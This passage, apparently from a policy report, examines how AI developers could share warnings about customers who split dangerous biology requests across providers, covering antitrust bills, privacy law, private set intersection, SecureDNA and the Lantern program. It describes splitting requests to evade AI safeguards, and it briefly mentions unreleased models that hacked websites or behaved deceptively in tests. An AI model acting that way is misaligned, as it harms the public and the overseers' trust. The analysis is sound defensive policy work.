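A customer could therefore still sue an AI developer for breaking a privacy law or its own contract. The banks' safe harbor under section 314(b), by contrast, also protects them from claims by the people they name.

The bill's protection for exchanging information does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising, boycotting or exchanging prices and costs. The three developers in the example could share a warning, but they could not rely on this protection if they agreed to refuse the customer.

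However, the ban on boycotts applies only to the part of the bill about exchanging information. A separate part protects agreements to delay or "otherwise limit" the release, deployment or use of AI, if the companies first notify the DOJ in writing of the risk and the proposed restriction. The developers might notify the DOJ once of a rule such as "nobody serves an account that two of us have flagged" and argue that it limits the use of AI. The sponsors evidently did not intend this, since *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary of the bill from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists boycotts without qualification among the things that would stay illegal. A court might agree with the sponsors, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the ban to both parts.

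Even companies that meet all the conditions could face an injunction if the Attorney General persuaded a court that their actions were likely to increase the covered risks overall.

### Would it cover a harmless-looking piece?

Suppose one of the three developers receives an ordinary question about growing a virus. It has no particular reason to suspect the customer, but the answer is one component on its checklist for biological weapons. Could it tell the other two developers who asked?

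The bill's wording is surprisingly favourable. It defines a covered risk as the *potential* for AI to substantially facilitate a weapon, and it lets companies share information "relating to" that risk in order to identify, prevent or investigate it. It does not require them to suspect the customer, so on its face it could cover sharing before suspicion, unlike section 314(b). It also does not require the customer to have broken any rule about access, which was the difficulty with the Frontier Model Forum's definition of a threat.

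The exclusive-purpose test would be harder to pass. If the developers shared only the questions that matched a component on an agreed checklist, they could justify each exchange as a weapons concern. But if they pooled all their biology questions, a plaintiff could point out that the records also showed which drug companies used which models, and for what. The developers would have to prove that no substantial part of the sharing served their commercial interests. That would be easier to prove if they shared less information, so the test should discourage the broadest pools.

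The list of risks also omits many harms. Planning a fraud or stalking a former partner, for example, would not normally be covered, even if someone split up the work. DNA makers could share information about AI that helps people design weapons. But if a customer split a DNA order among several makers without using AI, the makers would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law, including the cement case.

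### How far the bill has got

In June, Representative Bob Latta offered an earlier version in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It gave both the FTC and the DOJ notice of joint delays and the power to seek injunctions. It also withheld the exemption if either agency determined that the companies were acting in bad faith. The July bill leaves out the FTC, and the DOJ would have to convince a judge.

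Schiff and Banks filed another version on July 13 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). Unlike the later bill, the amendment did not list distillation by a hostile country alongside theft, but it included such distillation in its definition of unauthorised access. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation.

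Congress does not appear to have passed any of these versions. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and any bill still pending then would have to start again.

### The case for an exemption

Supporters of the bill argue that vague law stops useful conversations. According to an article in Just Security, in-house lawyers cannot simply tell technical staff to contact their counterparts at other companies, because antitrust risk depends so much on the facts. Startups have even less money for legal reviews, and none belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. The writers developed their earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute. The institute gave input to the sponsors' offices, and its president endorsed the bill in the sponsors' press release.

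That release, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), also includes endorsements from Google, the safety group Encode AI and Health-ISAC, which shares security warnings among health organisations. Encode AI's Sunny Gandhi said that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". That may be the best reason for outsiders to want the bill, because if developers still shared little after Congress had protected them, antitrust law would clearly not have been the main obstacle.

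Conservative think tanks also support the bill, mainly because of China. Gale Slater of American Compass acknowledged that sharing between rivals can create risks for competition, but thought it was well crafted to minimise them.

### Why many antitrust experts want only guidance

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) asked experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that agencies should issue guidance instead. One expert argued that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can rewrite a statute that technology has made outdated. Another said industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

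The argument that statutes become outdated came in response to a question about slowdowns, but it applies equally to warnings. For example, the bill lists six risks. If the list were in a guidance document instead, the agencies could add a seventh without waiting for Congress.

Just Security replies that guidance from the DOJ and FTC would not stop private plaintiffs or claims under state law. This is true but matters less for warnings than for slowdowns. To win an antitrust case, a customer who loses an account because of a mistaken warning must show harm to competition, not only to himself. That will be difficult if hundreds of other customers can still choose freely between the three developers. The customer's better claims would probably be under privacy law or the contract, and the bill would not block those. For warnings alone, a statement like the one from 2014 might give companies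 most of the antitrust reassurance they need.

### Objections to slowing down together

Most of the public opposition concerns joint delays. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. He wrote that the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for a waiver to begin work (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*).

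Within a week, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would reduce what subscribers get for their money. They want triple damages and an injunction. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption.

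The lawsuit could make companies more careful about sharing warnings of misuse, even though it does not challenge such warnings. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and cite Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. No court had accepted that reasoning when the plaintiffs filed their complaint, but a lawyer who reads it may still advise a client not to ask in public whether sharing warnings is legal.

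FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for regulation. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The worry is that large companies want both rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow and permission to stop competing with each other. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* links his doubts specifically to exemptions that would let companies agree on limits to AI development.

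The Trump administration took a similar view of AI companies' request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. But in April the administration had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, according to Just Security. It evidently distinguishes cooperation against outsiders who misuse a model from cooperation to release models later. Hanley and Rao (2026) were also writing about the pace of development when they called the companies' request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

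### Objections that also reach warnings

Some critics distrust any permission for these companies to work together. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give the most powerful companies in history an antitrust exemption to collaborate, because they could collude and stifle competition. His objection applies to sharing warnings as well as to delays. Employees who meet to discuss suspicious accounts might also discuss prices or release dates, and outsiders would struggle to find out.

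The bill addresses this with its internal controls and burden of proof, and by not protecting exchanges of prices. But those safeguards depend on somebody suing, and the bill requires companies to tell the DOJ only about joint delays, not warnings. The sponsors could ask for a yearly count of warnings and a description of their contents. Companies would then have to account for their conversations without giving the government each customer's details.

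Some of the Chamber's experts opposed industry exemptions on principle. One argued that Congress should regulate AI development directly. Direct regulation would be a stronger response to dangerous competition than letting competitors regulate themselves, but it would not help developers discover that they share a customer unless it also required them to compare records.

The bill's sponsors have made their task harder by putting warnings and joint delays in the same exemption. Ferguson and the *Buist* plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to slow down. A bill that protected only the exchange of warnings would avoid most of that dispute, but it would disappoint supporters who want to let companies delay a dangerous model together, and it would still face Hawley's objection.

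## Privacy law and private matching

The antitrust bill that Senators Schiff and Banks introduced would not stop a customer from suing an AI developer for breach of privacy. The developer's risk depends on where the customer lives and what the developer tells its competitors.

### Four things a provider could share

Suppose an AI provider suspects that a customer called Ben is collecting the parts of a dangerous biology task. It could share any of the following with its competitors, listed from least to most revealing.

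| What the provider shares | Example | What competitors learn about Ben |
|---|---|---|
| An attack pattern | A list of questions that are worrying in combination | Nothing |
| An account or payment identifier | Ben's email address | That another provider has him as a customer and suspects him |
| A summary of behaviour | A note that he asked about growing a virus | What he is working on |
| Full conversations | Everything he typed and every answer | Possibly his health, beliefs and relationships as well |

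Sharing attack patterns raises almost no privacy problem, and the Frontier Model Forum's members already do it. But these patterns can't reveal that the same person has accounts with three providers, which a shared identifier can. The identifier still doesn't show what that person's questions amount to when combined. To judge that, somebody needs at least a summary of the questions.

### Contents and records in US law

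The most important American statute here is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. According to FindLaw's January 2024 text of the Act, a company that offers the public an electronic communication service or a remote computing service may not knowingly disclose the *contents* of customers' communications to anyone, with some listed exceptions. But it may give account *records* to "any person other than a governmental entity", and needs a specific exception only to volunteer them to the government. If the Act covers AI providers, a provider can therefore share Ben's email address more freely with a competitor than with the FBI.

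Summaries probably count as contents, which the Act protects more strictly. It defines contents as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, according to *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's account of a 2026 conference panel. A note that Ben asked about growing a virus conveys the substance of his question without quoting it. Even Magnet's strings of ones and zeros might count as contents, since they record what the customer obtained. An email address with the label "suspected biological misuse" is harder to classify, and no court seems to have decided such a case.

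The exceptions for contents suit some kinds of misuse better than others. A provider may disclose contents when necessary to protect its own "rights or property", which might cover prompts from a rival that was distilling its model. This exception fits Ben's project less well, because the project threatens the public more than the provider. Another exception covers emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury, but it allows disclosure only to the government. A provider could use it to send Ben's conversations to the FBI, but not to Google.

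### Does the Act cover AI conversations?

Most lawyers who have written about the question think the Act covers exchanges with hosted AI models. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, notes that courts have treated data sent between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though the website is only a computer. Courts have also treated search queries as the contents of communications, so prompts and answers should qualify too. A federal agent who sought a warrant for ChatGPT records in 2025 cited the Act, although Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied an old template.

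Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion but found no reported decision that directly settles the question. The Perkins Coie panel also thought coverage likely, but warned that a court could disagree because the Act's definitions are outdated. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes that Congress add a modern definition of "processing services", which could remove some of the doubt.

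The strongest argument against coverage is a 2024 ruling in a murder case, in which the California Court of Appeal held that Meta and Snap fall outside the Act because they can access and use their customers' information for their own business. OpenAI may train its models on ChatGPT conversations unless the customer opts out, so a court that followed this reasoning might put ChatGPT outside the Act too. OpenAI could then give Ben's full conversations to a competitor without breaking this particular law. The digital rights group EFF (2024) and the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that the ruling would let companies disclose people's messages to other corporations. EFF later asked the California Supreme Court to reject the ruling, and that court does not appear to have decided yet. Neither court's decision would bind federal courts.

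### Privacy policies and no-retention contracts

Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), dated May 18, OpenAI may disclose American customers' personal data to competitors, which it calls "industry peers", to prevent illegal activity, to protect the public, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that a customer has broken its terms. It also receives information from "trusted security and safety partners". The policy doesn't name the Frontier Model Forum, but its wording is broad enough to cover sending and receiving the kind of warning that the Forum's members might exchange.

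Anthropic's policy was less explicit. A version that ConductAtlas copied allowed disclosure to third parties where necessary to protect anyone's health and safety or to enforce a contract, but did not mention competitors. A new policy took effect on July 8, 2026.

A privacy policy can't authorise what a statute forbids, and OpenAI's clause applies only to sharing "in compliance with the law". But the Stored Communications Act allows a company to disclose the contents of communications with the customer's consent. OpenAI could argue that Ben consented when he accepted the policy. Ben would reply that nobody reads such policies, and that a vague reference to industry peers did not make it clear that a competitor might read his conversations. The outcome could depend on how clearly OpenAI had explained the practice.

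The policy also excludes what business customers send through OpenAI's programming interface, which is covered by their own contracts. Some businesses have no-retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep prompts and answers after responding. The provider can still check each request as it arrives, but if a competitor's warning comes a week later, it has no conversations to search. It may also have little identifying information to match against the warning, because its customer is the business, which might run an app with thousands of users whose names the provider never sees.

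### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including an email address, and requires a legal basis for every use of it. Unlike US law, it does not distinguish between contents and records. The UK kept very similar rules after leaving the EU.

The most likely legal basis for warnings about misuse is *legitimate interest*. The company must have a lawful purpose, need the data to achieve it, and show that the customer's rights do not outweigh it. The GDPR's preamble gives fraud prevention and network security as examples. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) cites the legitimate interests of OpenAI and third parties as the basis for using data to prevent misuse of its services where no law specifically requires OpenAI to act. Customers can object to such processing, and the company must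 then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

It is settled that a company can have a legitimate interest in protecting its own service, but less clear that it can have one in protecting other people. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that Meta could not, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with the police to prevent crime, because doing so was unrelated to its commercial activity. An AI provider would argue that misuse of its model is related to its commercial activity. That argument is more persuasive for stolen credit cards than for a weapon that would harm strangers, and the American exception for rights and property has the same weakness.

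*Purpose limitation* bars a company from using data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected the data for. Ben gave his card number to pay for a subscription. To justify comparing it with a competitor's records, the provider would cite the security purposes in its privacy policy and safeguards such as encryption. A competitor that received the number to look for weapons projects could not then use it for marketing.

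The GDPR is stricter about data on criminal convictions and offences. A private company may process such data only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it, with safeguards. The Court of Justice has held that information about criminal proceedings can qualify even if they end without a conviction, and UK law expressly includes alleged offences. It is less clear whether a provider's private suspicion qualifies. If it does, a shared list of suspected weapon-makers would need a law to authorise it. Banks will be able to rely on Article 75 from 2027, but AI providers have no comparable provision.

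Customers also have a right, with limited exceptions, not to face purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Losing an account might count as a serious effect, especially if several providers closed a customer's accounts at once. The rule might still cover a provider that only sent a score and left others to act on it. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision when lenders relied heavily on it. A provider whose automatic warning led three others to close Ben's accounts could face the same argument.

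Finally, sending a European customer's details to an American competitor is a transfer abroad. It requires either a European Commission finding that the recipient's legal system protects data adequately, or safeguards such as standard contract terms approved by the Commission. OpenAI uses both for its own transfers. A pool could do the same, but one or the other would have to cover each member outside Europe.

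Each of these rules is well established, but nobody appears to have tested a scheme in which competing AI providers exchange the names of suspects.

### The case against pooling

People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, as Briefly's *AI Chatbot Companies Should Protect Your Conversations From Bulk Surveillance* points out. A bank might see that a customer has paid a clinic, while a chatbot's records may include what the customer fears the clinic will find. The Perkins Coie panel argued that chatbot records can be more sensitive than the phone location data that the Supreme Court has protected, because they contain people's private thoughts about illness, philosophy and love.

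Using separate providers gives customers some privacy. Someone can ask one company about work and another about a divorce, and neither learns about both. Pooling information takes that choice away from everyone in order to find a few people who abuse it. People who know that companies compare their questions may stop asking about a frightening symptom or an unpopular idea, and there will be no way to count how many questions went unasked.

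A shared list of suspects is dangerous even if it leaves out their conversations. In 2009 Britain's data protection regulator discovered that more than 40 construction companies had been using a secret file on over 3,000 workers. Some were listed for trade union activity or for complaining about safety. Companies could turn workers away from one site after another without telling them why, so the workers had no chance to correct the file.

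AI providers could do similar damage without any bad intent. Suppose Provider A flags a vaccine researcher by mistake, and Provider B closes her account because of the warning. Provider A then hears of the closure and takes it as confirmation. The two companies now seem to have separate reasons to suspect her, but both rest on one error. The US Constitution requires the government, but not private companies, to follow fair procedures before taking away certain rights. OpenAI's clause on sharing with industry peers contains no promise to tell the customer.

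The list would probably also grow. A scheme built to catch people making biological weapons could just as easily track protesters, or customers who break a minor rule. OpenAI's policy already permits sharing for any violation of its terms. Each addition might seem reasonable, because the system would already exist and adding a category would take little work.

A pool of conversations would also let government investigators search several companies' customers at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a 2025 warrant in which child exploitation investigators identified an unknown ChatGPT user by a prompt asking what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. They were looking for one person, but Pfefferkorn notes that a company able to find one account this way could probably list every account that sent a given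 prompt. Similar warrants, for the location data of everyone near a crime scene, grew to over a quarter of all US warrants Google received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply with them.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain someone's location history from a company, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). Judges may extend that reasoning to chatbots, but the ruling restrains only the government. The Court also left open whether the warrant in that case was reasonable.

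Private litigants can obtain the records too. In January 2026, a judge in a copyright case found that ChatGPT users' "sincere" privacy interests were adequately protected when OpenAI had to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, National Law Review reports. A month later, another judge ruled that lawyer–client privilege did not cover material a criminal defendant had produced with a consumer AI tool (Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers* (2026)). Not keeping another copy of a conversation is the surest way to protect it from all these people.

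### The case for a narrow scheme

Supporters of sharing can accept most of these objections and still defend a much smaller scheme. It would cover only a few harms that could kill large numbers of people. Providers would exchange identifiers, never conversations, and only after an employee had reviewed the suspicion. They would immediately delete identifiers that matched nothing, and delete the rest after a fixed period unless an investigation was under way. An outside auditor would check a sample of warnings and publish how many had been wrong. If a warning contributed to a customer losing an account, the provider would tell the customer once this could no longer harm an investigation. The customer could then appeal to somebody outside the company that made the mistake.

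Providers already scan conversations for misuse, so sending an email address to a competitor adds relatively little to the intrusion. Without shared warnings, a provider may refuse more biology questions or demand identity documents from everyone. Either would burden many more innocent people than sharing a short list of suspects would. The people a pandemic would kill also have rights, and they can't protect themselves by choosing another chatbot.

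This is a good reply to the objections to sharing identifiers after suspicion arises. It is a much weaker defense of pooling every conversation, which would copy the most sensitive records of people nobody suspects.

Even the narrow version involves compromises. If providers deleted identifiers after 90 days, they would not recognize someone who returned after a year. The auditor would need records of past decisions, including some about people who had been cleared. The limits would also have to bind the companies. The 2015 cybersecurity law requires them to remove unrelated personal information, but the 2026 antitrust bill does not. A contract that customers could enforce would be more reassuring than a policy that OpenAI could apply at its discretion.

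### Comparing two lists without showing them

Private matching can solve part of the privacy problem. It uses cryptography to find the entries that two parties' records have in common without revealing the rest. Suppose Provider A suspects Ana and Ben, while Provider B suspects Ben and Dev. Private matching lets them discover that they both suspect Ben, without A learning that B suspects Dev or B learning that A suspects Ana.

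A and B might try exchanging hashes, which are short codes calculated from the email addresses. Nobody can directly reverse a hash, but the same address always produces the same one, so B can hash every address it knows and look for matches in A's list. A computer that calculates ten million hashes a second would get through a billion addresses in 100 seconds. If Ana's address produces a match, B learns that A suspects her. Adding a secret key to the calculation would keep outsiders from guessing addresses, but A and B would both need the key to produce matching hashes, so either could still guess the other's entries.

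*Private set intersection* avoids this by giving each provider a secret that it never shares. One common version works as follows:

1. A and B use the same public method to turn each address into a number.
2. Each provider chooses a secret number and uses it to mask its own list. In this small example, A's secret is 3 and B's is 5. To mask a number, a provider raises it to the power of its secret, divides by 227 and keeps the remainder.
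3. They exchange the masked lists, and each provider masks the other's list with its own secret.
4. They compare the numbers that now carry both masks.

| Entry | Public number | After its own provider's mask | After both masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, on A's list | 20 | 55 | 178 |
| Ben, on A's list | 31 | 54 | **93** |
| Ben, on B's list | 31 | 138 | **93** |
| Dev, on B's list | 60 | 150 | 191 |

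Ben's entries match because the order of the masks makes no difference, so (31³)⁵ equals (31⁵)³. B receives 55 for Ana but can't test a guess at her address, because it doesn't know what number A would get by applying its secret to that address. With numbers this small, B could try every possible secret, but real systems use numbers so large that there is no known practical way to find the secret with ordinary computers.

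The method protects the lists but can't guarantee that their entries are genuine. If B put a million addresses on its list, it would find out which of them A suspected. A could guard against this by limiting the size of B's list, and an auditor could check where the entries came from.

The providers must also decide which customers to enter. If both enter only suspects, they will miss Ben whenever one of them doesn't suspect him. If A enters its suspects and B enters all its customers, A's suspicion alone is enough to match Ben, but A also learns which of its suspects use B. If both enter all their customers, they learn every customer they share. That information is commercially valuable, and exchanging it would be harder to defend under antitrust law.

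Privacy law still applies to providers that use the method. The Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no means of identifying the people in it. Providers could argue that this covers the masked entries that match nothing. But once they discover that they have Ben in common, they are processing personal data about him and need a legal basis for it.

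### How SecureDNA hides both the order and the hazard

DNA screening has a similar problem, with secrets on both sides. A customer's sequence may be a trade secret, and a list of the most dangerous sequences could help someone choose one. Plain hashes would protect neither, since a computer could hash the possible short sequences or the known ones and look for matches. SecureDNA, built by Baum and colleagues, uses what they call multi-party oblivious hashing, in which the computers applying the secret key cannot read what they are hashing.

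When a DNA maker receives an order, its software cuts the sequence into short overlapping windows, some only 30 base pairs long. An order of 1,500 base pairs contains 1,471 windows of that length. The software masks each window with a random value and sends the masked window to a group of key servers, none of which has the whole key. In an example from Baum and colleagues, five servers each hold a share, and any three can apply the key together without assembling it. The maker's software then removes the mask, which leaves a code that it could not have calculated alone.

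The maker sends these codes to a database of hazards encoded by the same process. The database looks for identical codes and returns a decision to accept the order, raise an alert or deny it. The database never receives the sequence, but its operator can see how long the order is and which hazards it matched, and may notice when two customers' orders share a window. The key servers limit how many codes anyone can request, which makes it impractical to guess billions of entries. To steal the key, a hacker would have to break into three of the five servers between key updates.

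The maker's part of the software processes about 1,100 base pairs a second on one processor core, so the 1,500-base-pair order would take about a second and a half. Baum and colleagues estimate that their prototype costs roughly $8,000 a year to run, for a capacity of 10 billion base pairs.

Baum and colleagues also ran SecureDNA on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces that makers in the United States, Europe and China had already produced, totaling 67 million base pairs. Over 99% passed, and the system would have denied 0.41% of the genes. They report no random false alarms, because every denied gene came from a hazard or a close relative of one. But many of the denied orders probably came from legitimate researchers, who would be delayed unless they had permission. SecureDNA therefore lets a laboratory's biosafety officer issue a digital certificate that releases the sequences the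 laboratory is approved to use.

The service is free and voluntary, and its developers have published the code except for the part that generates the hazard database. They describe the version they measured as an alpha prototype. They expect AI-designed proteins to make the service gradually less effective, because the database can only contain sequences that somebody has identified or predicted. As a partial remedy, they suggest storing the codes of past orders and giving the old keys to trusted parties, who would release them only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then trace a harmful sequence to its source without anyone having read the other orders.

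### What a match leaves undecided

Exact matching suits DNA because a fragment of a virus usually has the virus's letters, whichever company makes it. Exact matching could not connect the cake recipe and the playlist in the surprise-party example. More elaborate cryptography can find near matches, such as two spellings of a name, but this helps little when the pieces are deliberately different.

Providers could do more if their own software first labelled the pieces of a request against a common checklist, as Magnet does. Existing cryptographic methods could then combine the resulting strings and reveal only whether the party planner had reached the threshold. No company would learn what the others had supplied, but the companies would still have to match the planner's accounts first.

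A person would then have to decide whether the planner was really planning a party. That reviewer would need to read all three companies' records, but the American ban on disclosing contents may prevent the companies from showing them to one another. In an emergency, each company could send its conversations to a government agency, which could read them together, but an ordinary suspicion would not qualify as an emergency. The companies could still ask the customer for an explanation, or for consent to compare the conversations, but asking would alert a guilty customer.

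## Trust between competitors: incentives, errors and membership

Even if the law allowed all these exchanges, a company might keep its warnings to itself. Preparing a warning takes staff time, and much of the benefit goes to rivals. The warning may also reveal a valuable customer or a weakness in the sender's safeguards, and a regulator may later ask to see it.

### The temptation to receive and not send

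*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) treats security information sharing between companies as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. In the simplest version, each of *N* companies gains *G* from every other company that shares its security information, and loses *L* if it shares its own. *L* includes the hours spent writing reports and any loss of reputation or customers.

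Suppose six AI developers are deciding whether to share warnings. Each company's warnings are worth $1 million a year to each of the others, and sharing costs a company $3 million.

| What the six companies do | Result for a company that shares | Result for a company that withholds |
|---|---|---|
| All share | +$2 million | |
| Five share, one withholds | +$1 million | +$5 million |
| One shares, five withhold | –$3 million | +$1 million |
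| All withhold | | $0 |

A company saves $3 million by withholding, whatever the others do. All six can see this, so none shares, and each misses out on the $2 million it would have gained if all six had shared.

Universal sharing benefits the companies only if *G* is greater than *L*/(*N* – 1), which is $600,000 here. Warnings about distillation could easily be worth that much, because the developers are the victims. Warnings about a customer trying to build a weapon mostly protect the public. If they were worth only $500,000 to each rival, universal sharing would leave every company $500,000 worse off. The companies would have no commercial reason to agree to it, however much the public gained, so a government would have to require the sharing or help pay for it.

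*Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality* (2023) cites a literature review and survey of 25 respondents by Koepke, which lists free-riding and the risk that rivals will use the information to compete among the barriers to sharing. Naghizadeh and Liu describe a model by Gordon and colleagues in which companies spend less on their own security when they can rely on what others tell them. That would be a serious problem for sharing after suspicion, which works only if somebody is looking closely enough to become suspicious.

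Companies can have a reason to keep sharing when they deal with each other year after year. If the other five stopped sharing as soon as they caught a company withholding, that company would gain $3 million in the first year and then lose $2 million in every later year. Naghizadeh and Liu proved that cooperation can last among companies that care enough about the future, even if nobody can check perfectly who is being honest. The companies need either an outside body that rates their contributions or a way to tell one another whom they suspect of withholding.

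AI developers would find such ratings difficult, because a developer that sends no warnings about split requests may be withholding them or may have found none. An auditor could compare the developer's internal misuse cases with the warnings it sent, but the developer would have to let an outsider see those cases.

### What a regulator might do with a warning

In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum said the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if companies fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It also advised governments not to let participation in a sharing forum trigger a duty to report, because companies would then limit what they shared. The Forum represents companies with an interest in lighter regulation, so its advice is partly lobbying. But the advice fits the model, because a possible penalty increases *L*.

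Anthropic and OpenAI have had a more specific reason to worry since October, when the FTC subpoenaed them over possible consumer protection violations. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas (CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each is more than 50 pages long and covers documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

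If a developer tells its rivals that a customer obtained three parts of a weapons task before anyone noticed, the warning is also a dated, written admission that the developer's safeguards failed. A demand for documents on safety incidents could well cover it. Investigators could also check whether the developer's privacy policy had told customers about such sharing. The antitrust bill that Senators Schiff and Banks introduced would not help, because it offers no protection from consumer protection law.

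A neutral host might also be investigated. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the FTC's investigation includes METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. If a similar body held several developers' warnings, investigators could get them all with one subpoena.

But Curi connects the inquiry mainly with incidents in which the companies' own unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. There is no public sign that the FTC has asked for warnings about customers, or that any developer has shared less because of the inquiry. The inquiry could even encourage sharing, since a company that knew about a dangerous customer and told nobody would have trouble defending its silence. The most likely effect is that lawyers will remove details from warnings. A company that shares only an email address admits very little, but the recipient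 then has little to go on in judging what the customer is doing.

### Lantern: sharing signals about child abuse

Technology companies have overcome some of these obstacles to protect children. Their industry group, the Tech Coalition, runs Lantern, a programme launched in 2023 through which companies warn one another about child sexual exploitation. According to the group's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, 28 technology companies and three financial institutions had enrolled by the end of 2025. Each had to apply, sign a legal agreement and show that it had trained staff who could investigate signals by hand.

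A company that finds abuse on its own platform must have a person confirm the violation before it uploads a signal to Lantern. The company then labels the signal with at least one tag from a common list, and can add the names of other platforms it concerns. Lantern does not close accounts automatically. A company that receives the signal must investigate for itself, and may act only if it finds a violation of its own policies.

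Companies shared 983,602 signals in 2025. About 58% were web addresses and 38% were hashes. Most of the rest were keywords and prompts for AI models. Only 6,941 signals, or 0.7%, contained account information, the most useful kind for linking one person's activity on two platforms. The Tech Coalition wants companies to share more account signals because their number fell from the year before.

The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* provides earlier results for comparison. These figures exclude any action by the company that sent the signal.

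| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that shared signals | 8 | 15 |
| Companies that reported outcomes | 9 | 21 |
| Accounts acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses acted against | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content acted against | 7,048 | 17,778 |

More companies took part in 2025, yet they acted against 69% fewer accounts. The Tech Coalition warns that reporting is voluntary and that companies keep changing how they count, so the totals are minimums and the years are hard to compare. It also acknowledges that some signals are out of date when they arrive and that offenders have adapted to others. We cannot tell from the figures how much each factor contributed to the fall.

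Individual cases are better evidence of whether one company's signal can expose what another has missed. In one, Meta shared signals from an investigation into people suspected of producing and distributing abuse material. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used those signals to find 18 connected accounts. The Tech Coalition says the accounts' payments would have been difficult to connect with abuse without Meta's signals and the context it provided. On its own, Block saw what looked like ordinary payments, much as the second bank in the $27,000 example saw an ordinary deposit.

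In another case, some of Meta's signals matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had already removed, so for those accounts the sharing only confirmed earlier decisions. The Tech Coalition plans to record such matches. That would help separate new discoveries from confirmations, which is not possible with FinCEN's count of reports citing section 314(b).

AI developers are unlikely to match Lantern's success when they try to detect split requests. An abusive image is illegal whoever holds it, and a reviewer can recognise it without knowing what else the person did. No company wants to keep a customer who holds such images, so a rival gains nothing by learning that customer's name, but a question about growing a virus may come from a valuable pharmaceutical client. Lantern also runs on a system that one member, Meta, built and donated, although the Tech Coalition controls who has access. AI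 developers that have to hide their customers' identities from one another might insist on a more neutral host.

### Legal protection did not guarantee participation

Congress removed the legal obstacles to sharing in cybersecurity with the 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Under the Act, the federal agency CISA runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service through which companies and government bodies exchange technical signs of attacks. The service had 304 participants in 2020 and 105 in 2024, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. Participation fell even though the Act protected participants throughout that time.

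A few participants also supplied most of the information. About 9.9 million indicators passed through the service in 2021. In 2022 a government participant that had supplied around 9 million stopped contributing, and the total fell to about 810,000. It recovered to 10.3 million in 2024, mainly because one cybersecurity company joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators available to all participants.

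The free-rider model predicts many recipients and few contributors, but it does not explain why so many recipients left a free service. The inspector general blamed inadequate recruitment by CISA. Only 10 of the 135 participants the auditors asked for feedback responded, and those 10 found the service useful. Others may have left because they found it less useful.

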